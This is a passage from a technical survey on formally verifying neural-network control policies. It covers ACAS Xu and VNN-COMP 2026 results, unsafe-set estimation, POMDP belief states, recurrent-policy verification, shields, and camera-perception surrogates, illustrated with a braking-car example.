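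Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that for a network this leaves the inputs between the simulated ones unchecked, and they used Reluplex to examine ten properties:

- One property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking an average of about two hours and forty minutes each, and ran out of time on the other four.
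- Another concerns aircraft that are far apart vertically when the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should then either repeat that advisory or report no conflict. After 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already hinted at this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
- A third property says that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Here the specification was at fault.

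Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, so its proofs were not strictly sound. Katz and colleagues reduced the rounding errors but left a full guarantee of soundness to future work.

The ten properties now serve as a standard benchmark of 186 checks, each pairing a property with a network. In July 2026 three tools completed all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The property held in 139 checks and failed in 47. Checks that once took hours or never finished are now routine, though part of the improvement comes from modern graphics processors rather than better algorithms.

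### The 2026 verification competition

Those results come from an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools competed, gaining 10 points for each correct answer and losing 150 for each wrong one. α,β-CROWN won the regular track, solving 94% of the 3,373 checks. It combines linear bounds, automatically tuned slopes and branch-and-bound. Vibecheck came second with 92% and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

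Most of the benchmarks involve image classifiers and other networks that don't control anything. These five are the closest to learned control:

| Benchmark | What the tools check | Checks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories | 186 | Three tools solved all |
| cersyve | Learned safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | Three tools solved all |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a learned quadrotor controller | 80 | Two tools solved all; the next best solved 9 |
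| LinearizeNN | Whether a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler model of it | 60 | Nine tools solved all |
| Adaptive cruise control | Properties of one cruise-control network | 50 | One tool solved all; two solved 49 |

The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks come closest to checking a closed loop. Each combines the policy and the physics in a single network, so one pass through the network covers a full step of the loop. A later section explains how certificates extend such one-step results to whole runs. The networks are small, with at most about 4,000 parameters and six state variables. LSNC-ReLU models the physics with a neural network that approximates a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, so a proof covers the approximation and not the real aircraft.

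A verification tool that succeeds on ACAS Xu won't necessarily succeed on other policies. Marzari and colleagues report that many tools perform about equally on ACAS Xu but differ on policies for standard reinforcement-learning tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. On those policies, methods based on linear bounds scale better than exact solvers as the number of checks grows.

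The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the region than on the number of parameters. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It solved only 38 of 60 checks on much smaller classifiers, which their developers had trained specifically to be easy to verify, though the organisers had deliberately included many hard checks. The same network can be easy to verify over a small region and intractable over a large one.

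Wrong answers are a bigger concern for anyone relying on these tools. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate gave 955, largely because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. Most verifiers use sound mathematics, but programs have bugs and computers round numbers. Rounding can even lead two tools to opposite answers. On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties as true and 16 as false, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 false ones, so at least one property received both verdicts. No tool lost points. The rules allow such conflicts when a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

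Tools also get credit for correct answers whether or not they supply a proof. SobolBox only samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, so its "holds" verdicts are not proofs, but it solved all 60 LinearizeNN checks. Some benchmarks therefore have answers that the organisers know in advance. One consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems, much like the construction above, and a deliberately simple baseline tool gave 14 wrong answers on it. The organisers hope eventually to require every "holds" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

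### Finding every unsafe state

A verifier that finds a violation normally returns one example, which is less useful for retraining a policy than the full set of unsafe states.

Suppose the car must brake at least slightly whenever the obstacle is 40 to 60 m away and the speed is 10 to 12 m/s. The policy breaks this rule wherever x is 0 or less, or equivalently, wherever d is at least 5v. On a plot of distance against speed, these states form a triangle with corners at 50 m and 10 m/s, 60 m and 10 m/s, and 60 m and 12 m/s. The triangle fills a quarter of the region, and a single counterexample wouldn't show that the fault is this widespread.

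For a larger network, the unsafe set can consist of a huge number of irregular pieces. Branch and bound can approximate it with boxes. In the car's triangle, the largest box that fits (55 to 60 m, 10 to 11 m/s) covers half the area. Adding two smaller boxes raises the coverage to 75%, and four more raise it to 87.5%. Each further step needs twice as many new boxes as the last and adds half as much coverage.

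Finding the exact set is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. In the network built from 3-SAT clauses, the inputs that produce the output n are exactly the solutions, so a complete description of them would give their number. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since the count answers that question too. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy.

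Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. PREMAP uses linear bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are faster because they give only probabilistic guarantees. The table shows how much of the unsafe set each method found on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, and on Dubin's rejoin, in which one aircraft must join another in formation.

| Method | VCAS: coverage | VCAS: time | Dubin's rejoin: coverage | Dubin's rejoin: time |
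|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | – | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

On VCAS, leaving out the last tenth of the unsafe set cuts the time from almost two hours to 13 seconds or less. PREMAP's approximation error was zero on both tasks, while RF-ProVe's was 0.06% on VCAS and 0.3% on Dubin's rejoin. Errors this small hardly matter to an engineer choosing where to collect more training data. But the missing tenth matters for a proof of safety, because it consists entirely of unsafe states.

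### Grouping states into a finite model

All the methods so far analyse the network's internal calculations. Probabilistic model checking instead treats the policy as a black box and analyses a finite model of everything the policy can do, including the probability of each outcome.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a version for policies that choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. Starting from an initial state, their program asks the policy how likely it is to take each action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for the new states. In their example, a policy in state A moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to state C with probability 0.8, and moving down leads there with probability 0.4. The chance of going from A to C in one step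 is therefore

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Once the model is complete, a program called Storm calculates the probability that an event, such as a collision, happens at any point in a run. The network's size doesn't affect the method because the program uses only the policy's outputs.

For an obstacle-avoidance task, the model had 15,625 states and about 892,000 transitions. The analysis took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model, and gave an 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps. In the video game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker compared the full method with a shortcut that keeps only the policy's most likely action in each state. The collision probability was 0 with the shortcut and 1 with the full method. Even an unlikely action will almost certainly be taken eventually in a run with no time limit.

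The method requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that doesn't use memory. The car's distance and speed vary continuously, so an engineer would first have to group its states into cells, which loses information. Take a cell with distances from 0 to 20 m and speeds from 4 to 6 m/s. A car that brakes fully from 5 m/s stops with 14 m to spare if it starts 19 m away, but crashes if it starts 1 m away. Both starting states are in the same cell, so a sound model has to treat a crash as possible from the whole cell, which produces a false alarm for the car at 19 m.

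The alternative is to represent each cell by a single state, but then the model can omit real dangers. For example, if the model included the car's 48 m/s starts only at 220 and 270 m, it would omit the crash from 240 m.

Smaller cells reduce both problems, but halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the car and by 4,096 for the twelve-variable quadrotor. Bacci and Parker, whose work Gross and Spieker summarise, keep such models sound by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They use mixed-integer programming to determine what the network can do within a cell, and refine the model where it is too imprecise. But this requires analysing the inside of the network again, and Gross and Spieker note that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

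### What a one-decision check leaves open

Except for model checking, the methods in this section check only single decisions. One second later, the car may be outside the region that the proof covers. For example, a car that starts 30 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes fully is 20 m away at 4 m/s one second later, where x is 0 and the policy stops braking. The car brakes again after another second and stops 12 m from the obstacle, but the proof about the original region can't establish that.

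One remedy is to check several decisions at once. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) used a solver to search for a sequence of up to k states that starts in a permitted state, follows the policy and the environment at every step, and includes a bad state. They applied this to learned systems for video streaming, cloud computing and internet congestion control. A natural requirement for video streaming is that the system shouldn't switch to low resolution when the latest high-resolution segments have all downloaded quickly. The solver found counterexamples to several of the requirements they tested, and two states were often enough. If it finds none, however, the system may still fail after more than k steps, and each extra step requires more computation. A later section describes how verifiers track whole sets of states from step to step and why their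 guarantees weaken as the number of steps grows.

An engineer also has to allow for sensor errors. If the rangefinder can be wrong by up to 5 m, a claim about true distances between 20 and 30 m has to cover all readings between 15 and 35 m. The claim still holds in this case, because x then lies between 3 and 9 and the car still brakes fully. To widen the region correctly, the engineer has to know how large the error can be.

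## What can an agent know about the state it is in?

So far the car has known its exact distance and speed. Suppose it now has only a camera, and a single frame shows the distance to the obstacle but not the car's speed. A frame taken 20 m from the obstacle looks the same whether the car is moving at 4 m/s or 12 m/s, but the car needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s and 12 + 6 = 18 m to stop from 12 m/s.

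A policy whose only input is the current frame has to brake equally hard in both cases, and no braking strength suits both. At 12 m/s, the car crashes unless it brakes with a strength above 5. At 4 m/s, any strength of 4 or more stops the car 16 m from the obstacle, so it fails the earlier requirement to stop within 10 m of it. More training can't fix this, because the frame doesn't show the car's speed.

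An agent can work out its speed if it remembers its last observation and its last action. If the frame from one second ago showed 24 m and the car didn't brake, the car covered 4 m in that second and is still going 4 m/s. If that frame showed 38 m and the car braked fully, the car covered 18 m and slowed from 18 to 12 m/s.

### Belief states

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has all the parts of an ordinary Markov decision process and three more:

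- a set of observations Z
- an observation function O, which gives the probability O(z | s) of receiving observation z in state s
- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state

The agent receives z and never s itself. What it can know about s is its belief state b, which gives the probability of each state in light of all past actions and observations. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

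b'(s') = O(z | s') × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum runs over all states s that the system might have been in, and N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car is 20 m away and its belief gives a 90% probability to a speed of 4 m/s and 10% to 12 m/s. It brakes fully for one second. It is now either 16 m away and stationary, or 8 m away and going 6 m/s. The camera software reports only "near" or "far". It reports "near" 90% of the time at 8 m and 20% of the time at 16 m. This time it reports "near".

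| State after braking | Belief before the report | Probability of "near" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m, 0 m/s | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.27 = 2/3 |
| 8 m, 6 m/s | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3 |

One report has raised the probability of the dangerous state from 10% to 33%.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. A planner can therefore treat the POMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. But even with two possible states, there are infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1.

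### What algorithms can decide

Because of these infinitely many beliefs, finding the policy with the highest expected discounted reward is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, even with a complete model. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, credit this result to a 1999 paper by Madani, Hanks and Condon. The result concerns the exact optimum, and an algorithm can still get within any chosen margin of the best value because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

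Some safety questions are easier, such as whether any policy can reach a goal with probability 1 while never entering an unsafe state. Carr and colleagues note that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists, but its running time must grow exponentially in the worst case. The question is decidable because the answer depends only on which states are possible, and a finite process has finitely many sets of possible states.

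According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy returns to a goal again and again with probability 1. But it is undecidable whether some policy eventually enters a set of good states and stays there for ever with probability 1. For a car in traffic, staying in good states might mean reaching a safe following distance and then keeping it.

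Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that such questions become decidable if the policy is limited to finite memory. They are then EXPTIME-complete for a broad class of goals that includes all those above, but the policy may need an exponentially large memory.

All these results are about whether a suitable policy exists in a process with finitely many states. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies how to verify a given policy, represented by a ReLU network, when the state consists of real numbers. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether such a system eventually reaches a given goal, even if the policy receives the full state and every action has exactly one outcome.

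The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into the closed loop. Two real numbers encode the machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head, and each step of the loop carries out one step of the machine. The system reaches its goal exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision and runs of unlimited length. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) showed in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that limiting the length of runs is enough to make the problem decidable for systems built from linear pieces. Their result also covers policies with memory and environments that the agents only partly observe.

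### Policies with memory

Few learned policies calculate beliefs, since the update requires the probabilities P and O, which designers often don't know. The usual alternative is a recurrent neural network, which stores numbers from one step to the next. At each step it takes in the new observation and the stored numbers, and returns an action and updated numbers. Researchers call the stored numbers the network's hidden state, but "memory state" is a clearer name because the numbers belong to the policy and not to its surroundings.

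In the simplest case, the car's memory state could be its previous distance and braking strength. If the current frame shows 20 m, the car should coast when its memory state is (24 m, 0) but brake fully when it is (38 m, 6), so a verifier that uses only the current observation can't determine whether the policy's action is right.

Marzari and colleagues therefore formulate the problem in terms of both. Given a policy f, a current observation o and a set Y of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to determine whether

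f(h, o) is in Y for some h in H*

Here H* is the set of feasible memory states, those that some actual history of observations and actions would produce. It depends on both the environment and the policy, because the policy's actions shape its history.

No simple formula describes H*, so verifiers usually replace it with an over-approximation, such as a separate range for each stored number. Suppose only the two histories above can bring the car to 20 m. The ranges are then 24 to 38 m for the previous distance and 0 to 6 for the previous braking. Together they also allow (38 m, 0), the memory state of a car that covered 18 m without braking and is still going 18 m/s. That car needs 36 m to stop and has only 20 m, so the verifier reports a possible collision.

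The report is a false alarm because a car 38 m away at 18 m/s always brakes fully under this policy, so (38 m, 0) never occurs. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness, but the problem is worse with memory because each step passes the impossible combinations to the next.

### Filtering out impossible histories

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much difference impossible histories make. They also proved that calculating exactly what share of memory states leads to a violation is #P-hard. They hold the observation fixed and treat the memory state as the network's input, which makes the task the same as measuring the unsafe set of an ordinary network. The previous section showed that this is #P-hard.

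Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share instead. During training, it records which memory states occur with which environment states. It uses these records to train a second network, a classifier that predicts whether a memory state is feasible in a given environment state. To check the policy in that environment state, it draws memory states at random, discards those that the classifier rejects, and counts how often the policy misbehaves with the rest.

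In one test task, a robot crosses a grid in which about a fifth of the cells contain obstacles, and it senses only the neighbouring cells. The table shows the average share of memory states that led the robot to choose a move ending in a collision. The slow baseline adapts an existing bound-based verifier. It uses the same classifier except on the smallest grid, where it could use the exact set of feasible memory states.

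| Grid | Numbers in memory | Slow baseline | Sampling without the filter | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% |

On the smallest grid, more than 90% of the apparent violations came from histories that can't happen. RNN-ProVe took about 0.03 seconds per estimate, while the baseline took almost four minutes on the 4 × 4 grid and over 17 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid.

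In the largest case, two robots had to work together to push a box on a 20 × 20 grid, and each robot had 32 numbers in memory. The estimated share of violations was 1.73% for the worse robot.

These estimates are not proofs. With 99% confidence, the result for the 16 × 16 grid is accurate to within 2.61 percentage points, so the true share could be anything from zero to 3.4%. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the sampling error, so reducing that error to 0.001 percentage points at the same confidence would take RNN-ProVe about 26 billion feasible samples. The classifier would also have to be nearly perfect. The percentages are shares of memory states, not of runs, so a memory state that occurs often counts the same as one that rarely occurs.

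### Extracting a finite-state controller

Another approach replaces the network's memory with the simpler memory of a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of nodes and is always in one of them. For each node and observation, a table lists the action to take and the node to move to next. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that verifying a recurrent network in a POMDP is hard in general, while efficient methods exist for verifying finite-state controllers. The controller and the process together form a finite model without any hidden choices, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse as described in the previous section.

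In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract such controllers from trained recurrent networks. They insert a small extra network that compresses the memory state into a few values, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1. Three such values give at most 3³ = 27 combinations, and each combination that occurs becomes a memory node. They then run the modified network many times and record which node follows which.

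A small example shows why the number of nodes matters. An agent has to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9 in a process with five states, three of which look identical to it. A controller with one node has to treat those three states alike. If it always moves up, it reaches the target with probability 1/3. A controller with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

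When the model checker finds that a controller fails, it identifies the critical decisions. Carr and colleagues then look at how random the controller's choices are at those points. Nearly random choices suggest that the network hasn't learned what to do there, so the researchers train it further on those situations. If the choices are definite but wrong, the researchers allow the controller more memory nodes.

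Their largest case was a navigation task with 160,000 states and moving obstacles. After about two and a quarter hours, they had a controller with nine memory nodes that had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without a collision. PRISM-POMDP, a tool that calculates policies for POMDPs directly, ran out of memory on a version with 625 states.

The controllers can be suboptimal, with an expected cost about 10% higher than another solver's on two small tasks. A more important limitation is that the proof applies only to the extracted controller. Rounding the memory can change the policy's actions, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller instead of the original network.

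### Verifying the network directly

Akintunde and colleagues keep the original network and limit the number of steps. Their environments are non-deterministic, meaning that an action can have several outcomes, and the verifier has to consider them all without knowing their probabilities. The method encodes the network, the environment and the negated requirement as mixed-integer constraints, either in one large problem or in many smaller ones that can be solved in parallel.

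They tested this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system of nine networks with 100 ReLUs each that tells a pilot to climb or descend. A pilot can follow an instruction more or less briskly, which they modelled as up to three possible accelerations each second. Over ten seconds, that allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. In an encounter where the aircraft starts by descending towards another at 19.5 feet per second, they proved that it stays more than 100 feet above or below the other for all ten seconds. At 22.5 feet per second, they found a sequence in which the vertical gap shrinks to under 98 feet by the third second.

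This covers uncertainty about what will happen next, but the networks in these tests receive the true state and have no memory. Hosseini and colleagues model agents whose observations may leave out some of the state and whose policies can be recurrent networks, which have memory. Several agents can act at once. The environment has to consist of linear pieces, as the car's two equations do, or the engineer has to approximate it with linear pieces.

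They use three techniques to reason about runs:

- Unrolling checks the first k steps together, like the method that Kazak and colleagues applied to video streaming.
- Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and memory state. Such a run can repeat for ever, so it can disprove a claim that something eventually happens.
- Invariant synthesis looks for a set of states that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe for runs of any length.

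Since the general problem is undecidable, the last two techniques can't succeed in every case. Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two standard collections of reinforcement-learning environments. The methods verified requirements that have no time limit, which no earlier method had done for systems of this kind. For requirements with a time limit, they were faster than the previous best method on every problem, by up to ten times.

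### Shields for sets of possible states

A designer can also leave the policy unverified and block its unsafe actions with a shield. The difficulty under partial observability is that the shield doesn't know the true state either. It can instead keep track of the belief support, which is the set of all states with a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the new support contains every state that

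- the system could have reached from some state in the old support by taking action a, and
- could have produced observation z.

This update needs no probabilities. The designer only has to know which transitions and observations are possible.

An action is safe if it is safe in every state of the support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability under the agent's belief. Suppose the car's camera shows 20 m and its speed could be 4 or 12 m/s. A shield that only has to prevent collisions must allow for 12 m/s. If the car can brake with whole-number strengths from 0 to 6, the shield permits only 6. Such shields can be overly cautious because they apply the same restriction whether the probability of the higher speed is one in three or one in a million.

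Shields can also enforce that the agent reaches a goal. If the car must both avoid the obstacle and come to rest within 10 m of it, no policy can guarantee success once the speed is ambiguous at 20 m, as the start of this section showed. The shield therefore has to block earlier actions that could lead to this ambiguity. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) describes how to compute a large collection of supports from which success is still possible. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system within this collection.

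Carr, Junges and colleagues worked out how accurate the designer's model has to be. A shield that only prevents unsafe states needs a model that includes every transition that can happen, though the model may also include some that never do. A shield that also keeps the goal reachable needs a model with exactly the right transitions. Even then, the agent has to keep trying all permitted actions to be sure of reaching the goal, and there is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes.

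In their experiments, agents given the belief support as an extra input but no shield still took unsafe actions, because the support describes which states the agent may be in, not where an action may lead. Agents trained with a shield learned to imitate it, and the researchers could gradually switch it off afterwards. Switching it off removes the safety guarantee, so this approach suits cases where the shield is stricter than safety requires.

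The main obstacle is the number of supports. A process with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for ten states and about 10³⁰¹⁰ for the car with its 10,000 cells. Most never occur, but calculating a shield for the whole process still becomes impractical at around 10,000 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the process into overlapping parts and calculates a shield for each. If the support extends over several parts, the agent can take an action only if the shields for all those parts allow it.

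The largest process they could shield as a whole had 10,368 states. They shielded one with 49,235 states by parts in 77 minutes. They also shielded a larger one by parts, whose full model exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours. They describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but it is about fivefold among the processes whose size they report.

Agents without a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Agents with either kind of shield never broke them. After training, 95% of the shielded agents' runs succeeded, compared with 40% of the unshielded agents' runs.

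All of these tasks take place on grids, and the researchers chose the divisions by hand to fit each grid's layout. Which states have zero probability also depends on the model. If the car's designer forgot that brakes are weaker on a wet road, the true state could have zero probability in the model, and the shield would then permit actions that cause a crash.

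## Can a system that acts on camera images be verified?

Suppose the braking car uses camera images to estimate its distance from an obstacle. To prove that it stops in time, a verifier has to consider every image the camera could record in each state, and no equation gives that set. An image taken 20 m from the obstacle also depends on the weather, the light, the obstacle's colour and whatever else is on the road. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) give the example of requiring software to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead as a car 5 m ahead. This requirement has no precise mathematical meaning, because nobody can define the set of all such images.

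Verifying the system on every possible combination of pixels would cover far too many images. A 32 × 32 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms, nearly all of which look like static. Verifying it only on slight changes to each pixel of one photograph would miss the effects of a lower sun or a different viewpoint, which change many pixels at once and by large amounts.

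Researchers therefore replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model of the camera that a verifier can analyse. If e stands for everything in the environment that affects the image, one step of the real closed loop is

s' = f(s, policy(camera(s, e)))

The surrogate g takes a few numbers z, called latents, in place of e:

s' = f(s, policy(g(s, z)))

When g is a neural network, g and the policy form a single network whose only inputs are the state and the latents. With two latents, the car's network has four inputs instead of 1,024 pixels, and a verifier can apply the linear bounds described earlier.

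The latents determine how much variation between images the proof covers. For example, a surrogate without latents produces one image for the car at 45 m and 10 m/s. If the car reads the distance correctly from that image, it brakes fully and slows to 4 m/s. With a latent that shifts the reading by up to 5 m either way, the reading can be anywhere from 40 to 50 m, the braking strength from 0 to 6, and the next speed from 4 to 10 m/s. The verifier has to follow all these possibilities, so covering more variation makes the proof harder.

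### A generator in place of the camera

The first surrogates of this kind were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label for each image, in this case the state.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this to an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. The state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. They trained the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. Two latents represent differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

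Most verifiers at the time could handle only simple ReLU networks, so the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate the generator. They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only images of the gaps between dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images with dashes. The chosen generator still produced flawed images at the extremes of its latent range, so the researchers narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

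With this surrogate, they proved that an aircraft starting within 10 m of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To estimate what the generator misses, they calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image it could make. In the worst case, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle in the two images.

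A GAN's latents are random numbers without a fixed physical meaning. A range of ±0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular lighting or runway markings, so an engineer can't tell which conditions the proof covers.

### Geometry and perception contracts

In a simple scene, geometry can replace the learned generator. For example, the edges of a runway are straight lines, and perspective determines where they appear in the image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, and represents uncertainty about the image as geometric changes to it. The method is sound for the images this mapping describes. But Cai and colleagues note that geometric camera models don't extend to complex scenes, where much of the variation doesn't come from viewpoint.

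A perception contract specifies, for each true state, a set of readings that the perception software may return, which removes the need to model images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) states the two conditions that a contract has to meet. Conformance means that the software's actual reading is always in the set. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever reading in the set it receives.

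In the braking-car example, the earlier requirement of full braking at 20 to 30 m and 10 to 12 m/s still held with reading errors of 5 m, but a contract can allow larger errors. In the slowest and most distant of these states, 10 m/s and 30 m, the car brakes fully for any reading up to 45 m, so a contract that allows errors of up to 15 m is correct in this region. The algebra can't establish whether the software's errors actually stay below 15 m.

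Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, build contracts in a similar way for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They divide the states into regions and fit a linear function to the software's typical readings in each. They then calculate the largest deviation from this function at which the vehicle stays safe. A program-checking tool verifies the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera and its neural network.

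This proves correctness, but they could only measure conformance to the contract on sample images. More than 90% of the readings satisfied the contract in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space. They warn against treating such a percentage as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the test images may not be distributed like those in real use.

A contract covers every cause of error, as long as the reading stays within the permitted set. The verifier's work doesn't depend on the size of the image or the perception network, so researchers have been able to analyse larger systems. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the approach to flight systems with 6 and 12 state variables, including an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The method also identifies conditions that may make a system unsafe, such as a low sun. However,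 the verifier has to treat every reading in the set as possible, including readings that no real image would produce.

### World models with and without variation

More recent surrogates are world models, networks that learn to generate what an agent would observe in its environment. Researchers disagree about whether such a model should have latent variables.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latents make verification needlessly harder. Because a GAN's latents have no physical meaning, the verifier has to allow a wide range for them, which produces a much larger set of images than the camera would record. Their deterministic world model has no latents and produces one image for each state.

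They train the image model to be accurate at the pixels that affect the policy's actions. To find these pixels, they cover small patches of a real image and record how much the policy's action changes. Errors at those pixels then count more in training. They also penalize the model when the policy acts differently on the generated image than on the real one. They keep this penalty small because a large one made the images much worse while hardly improving the actions. Because the training depends on the policy, the resulting model is specific to that policy and is not a general model of the camera.

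On four control tasks, the deterministic model matched the simulated camera's images more closely than a GAN did, and the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the GAN. Three of these tasks are simple simulations in which the image depends only on the state, so a deterministic model misses no variation there, but on a real road it would miss every change in light and weather.

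*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, keeps the latents but gives them physical meanings. In their model of a driving scene, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent mainly changes its appearance. They trained the model in about 30 seconds on about 150 simulated drives, each with the sun at a different altitude.

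An engineer can say exactly which conditions this latent range represents, though it leaves out rain, fog and other traffic. The verifier also allows the sun's altitude to change freely between decisions, so it covers impossible sequences, such as the sun jumping from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. These sequences can cause false alarms, but they can't cause the verifier to miss a crash, because it also covers the constant altitudes of a real drive.

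### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues introduced a benchmark that closely resembles the braking car. Its state consists of the distance d to a stopped vehicle and the speed v. The policy sets a braking command u between 0 and 1 twenty times a second, and the state changes as follows:

d' = d − 0.05v

v' = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car therefore slows by 2.53 m/s every second without braking and by 7.93 m/s with full braking.

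One network uses a 32 × 32 camera image to estimate the distance. A second network receives this estimate and the true speed, and returns the braking command. A single frame is enough because the speed doesn't come from the camera. The braking network learned through deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains a third network to estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state. The braking network learns to choose the action with the highest estimate.

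The car must stop before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero. Akinwande and colleagues follow each run for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. That is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without braking, so the only question is whether it hits the obstacle first.

The benchmark covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 100 × 100 cells. A cell counts as verified only if the car stays safe when it starts from every state in the cell, for every image the surrogate can produce. One simulated crash falsifies a cell.

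Using a GAN with four latents as the surrogate, Cai and colleagues found crashes in 3,463 cells and verified 2,669. The other 3,868, almost 39%, remained unresolved. Their method rounds the set of possible states up to whole cells, so if the set extends even slightly into the next cell, the method adds all of that cell. Each cell is 60 cm long, but in the slowest cells the car moves at most 1.5 cm per decision. When they analysed one decision at a time, this rounding extended the computed set to the obstacle, and they couldn't verify any cells. They verified 384 cells by analysing two decisions together, and 2,669 by analysing three.

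Making decisions less often made the proof easier, because the car moves further between decisions relative to the size of a cell. At 10 decisions a second, only 7.4% of the cells remained unresolved, though the number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7%.

### Resolving the remaining cells

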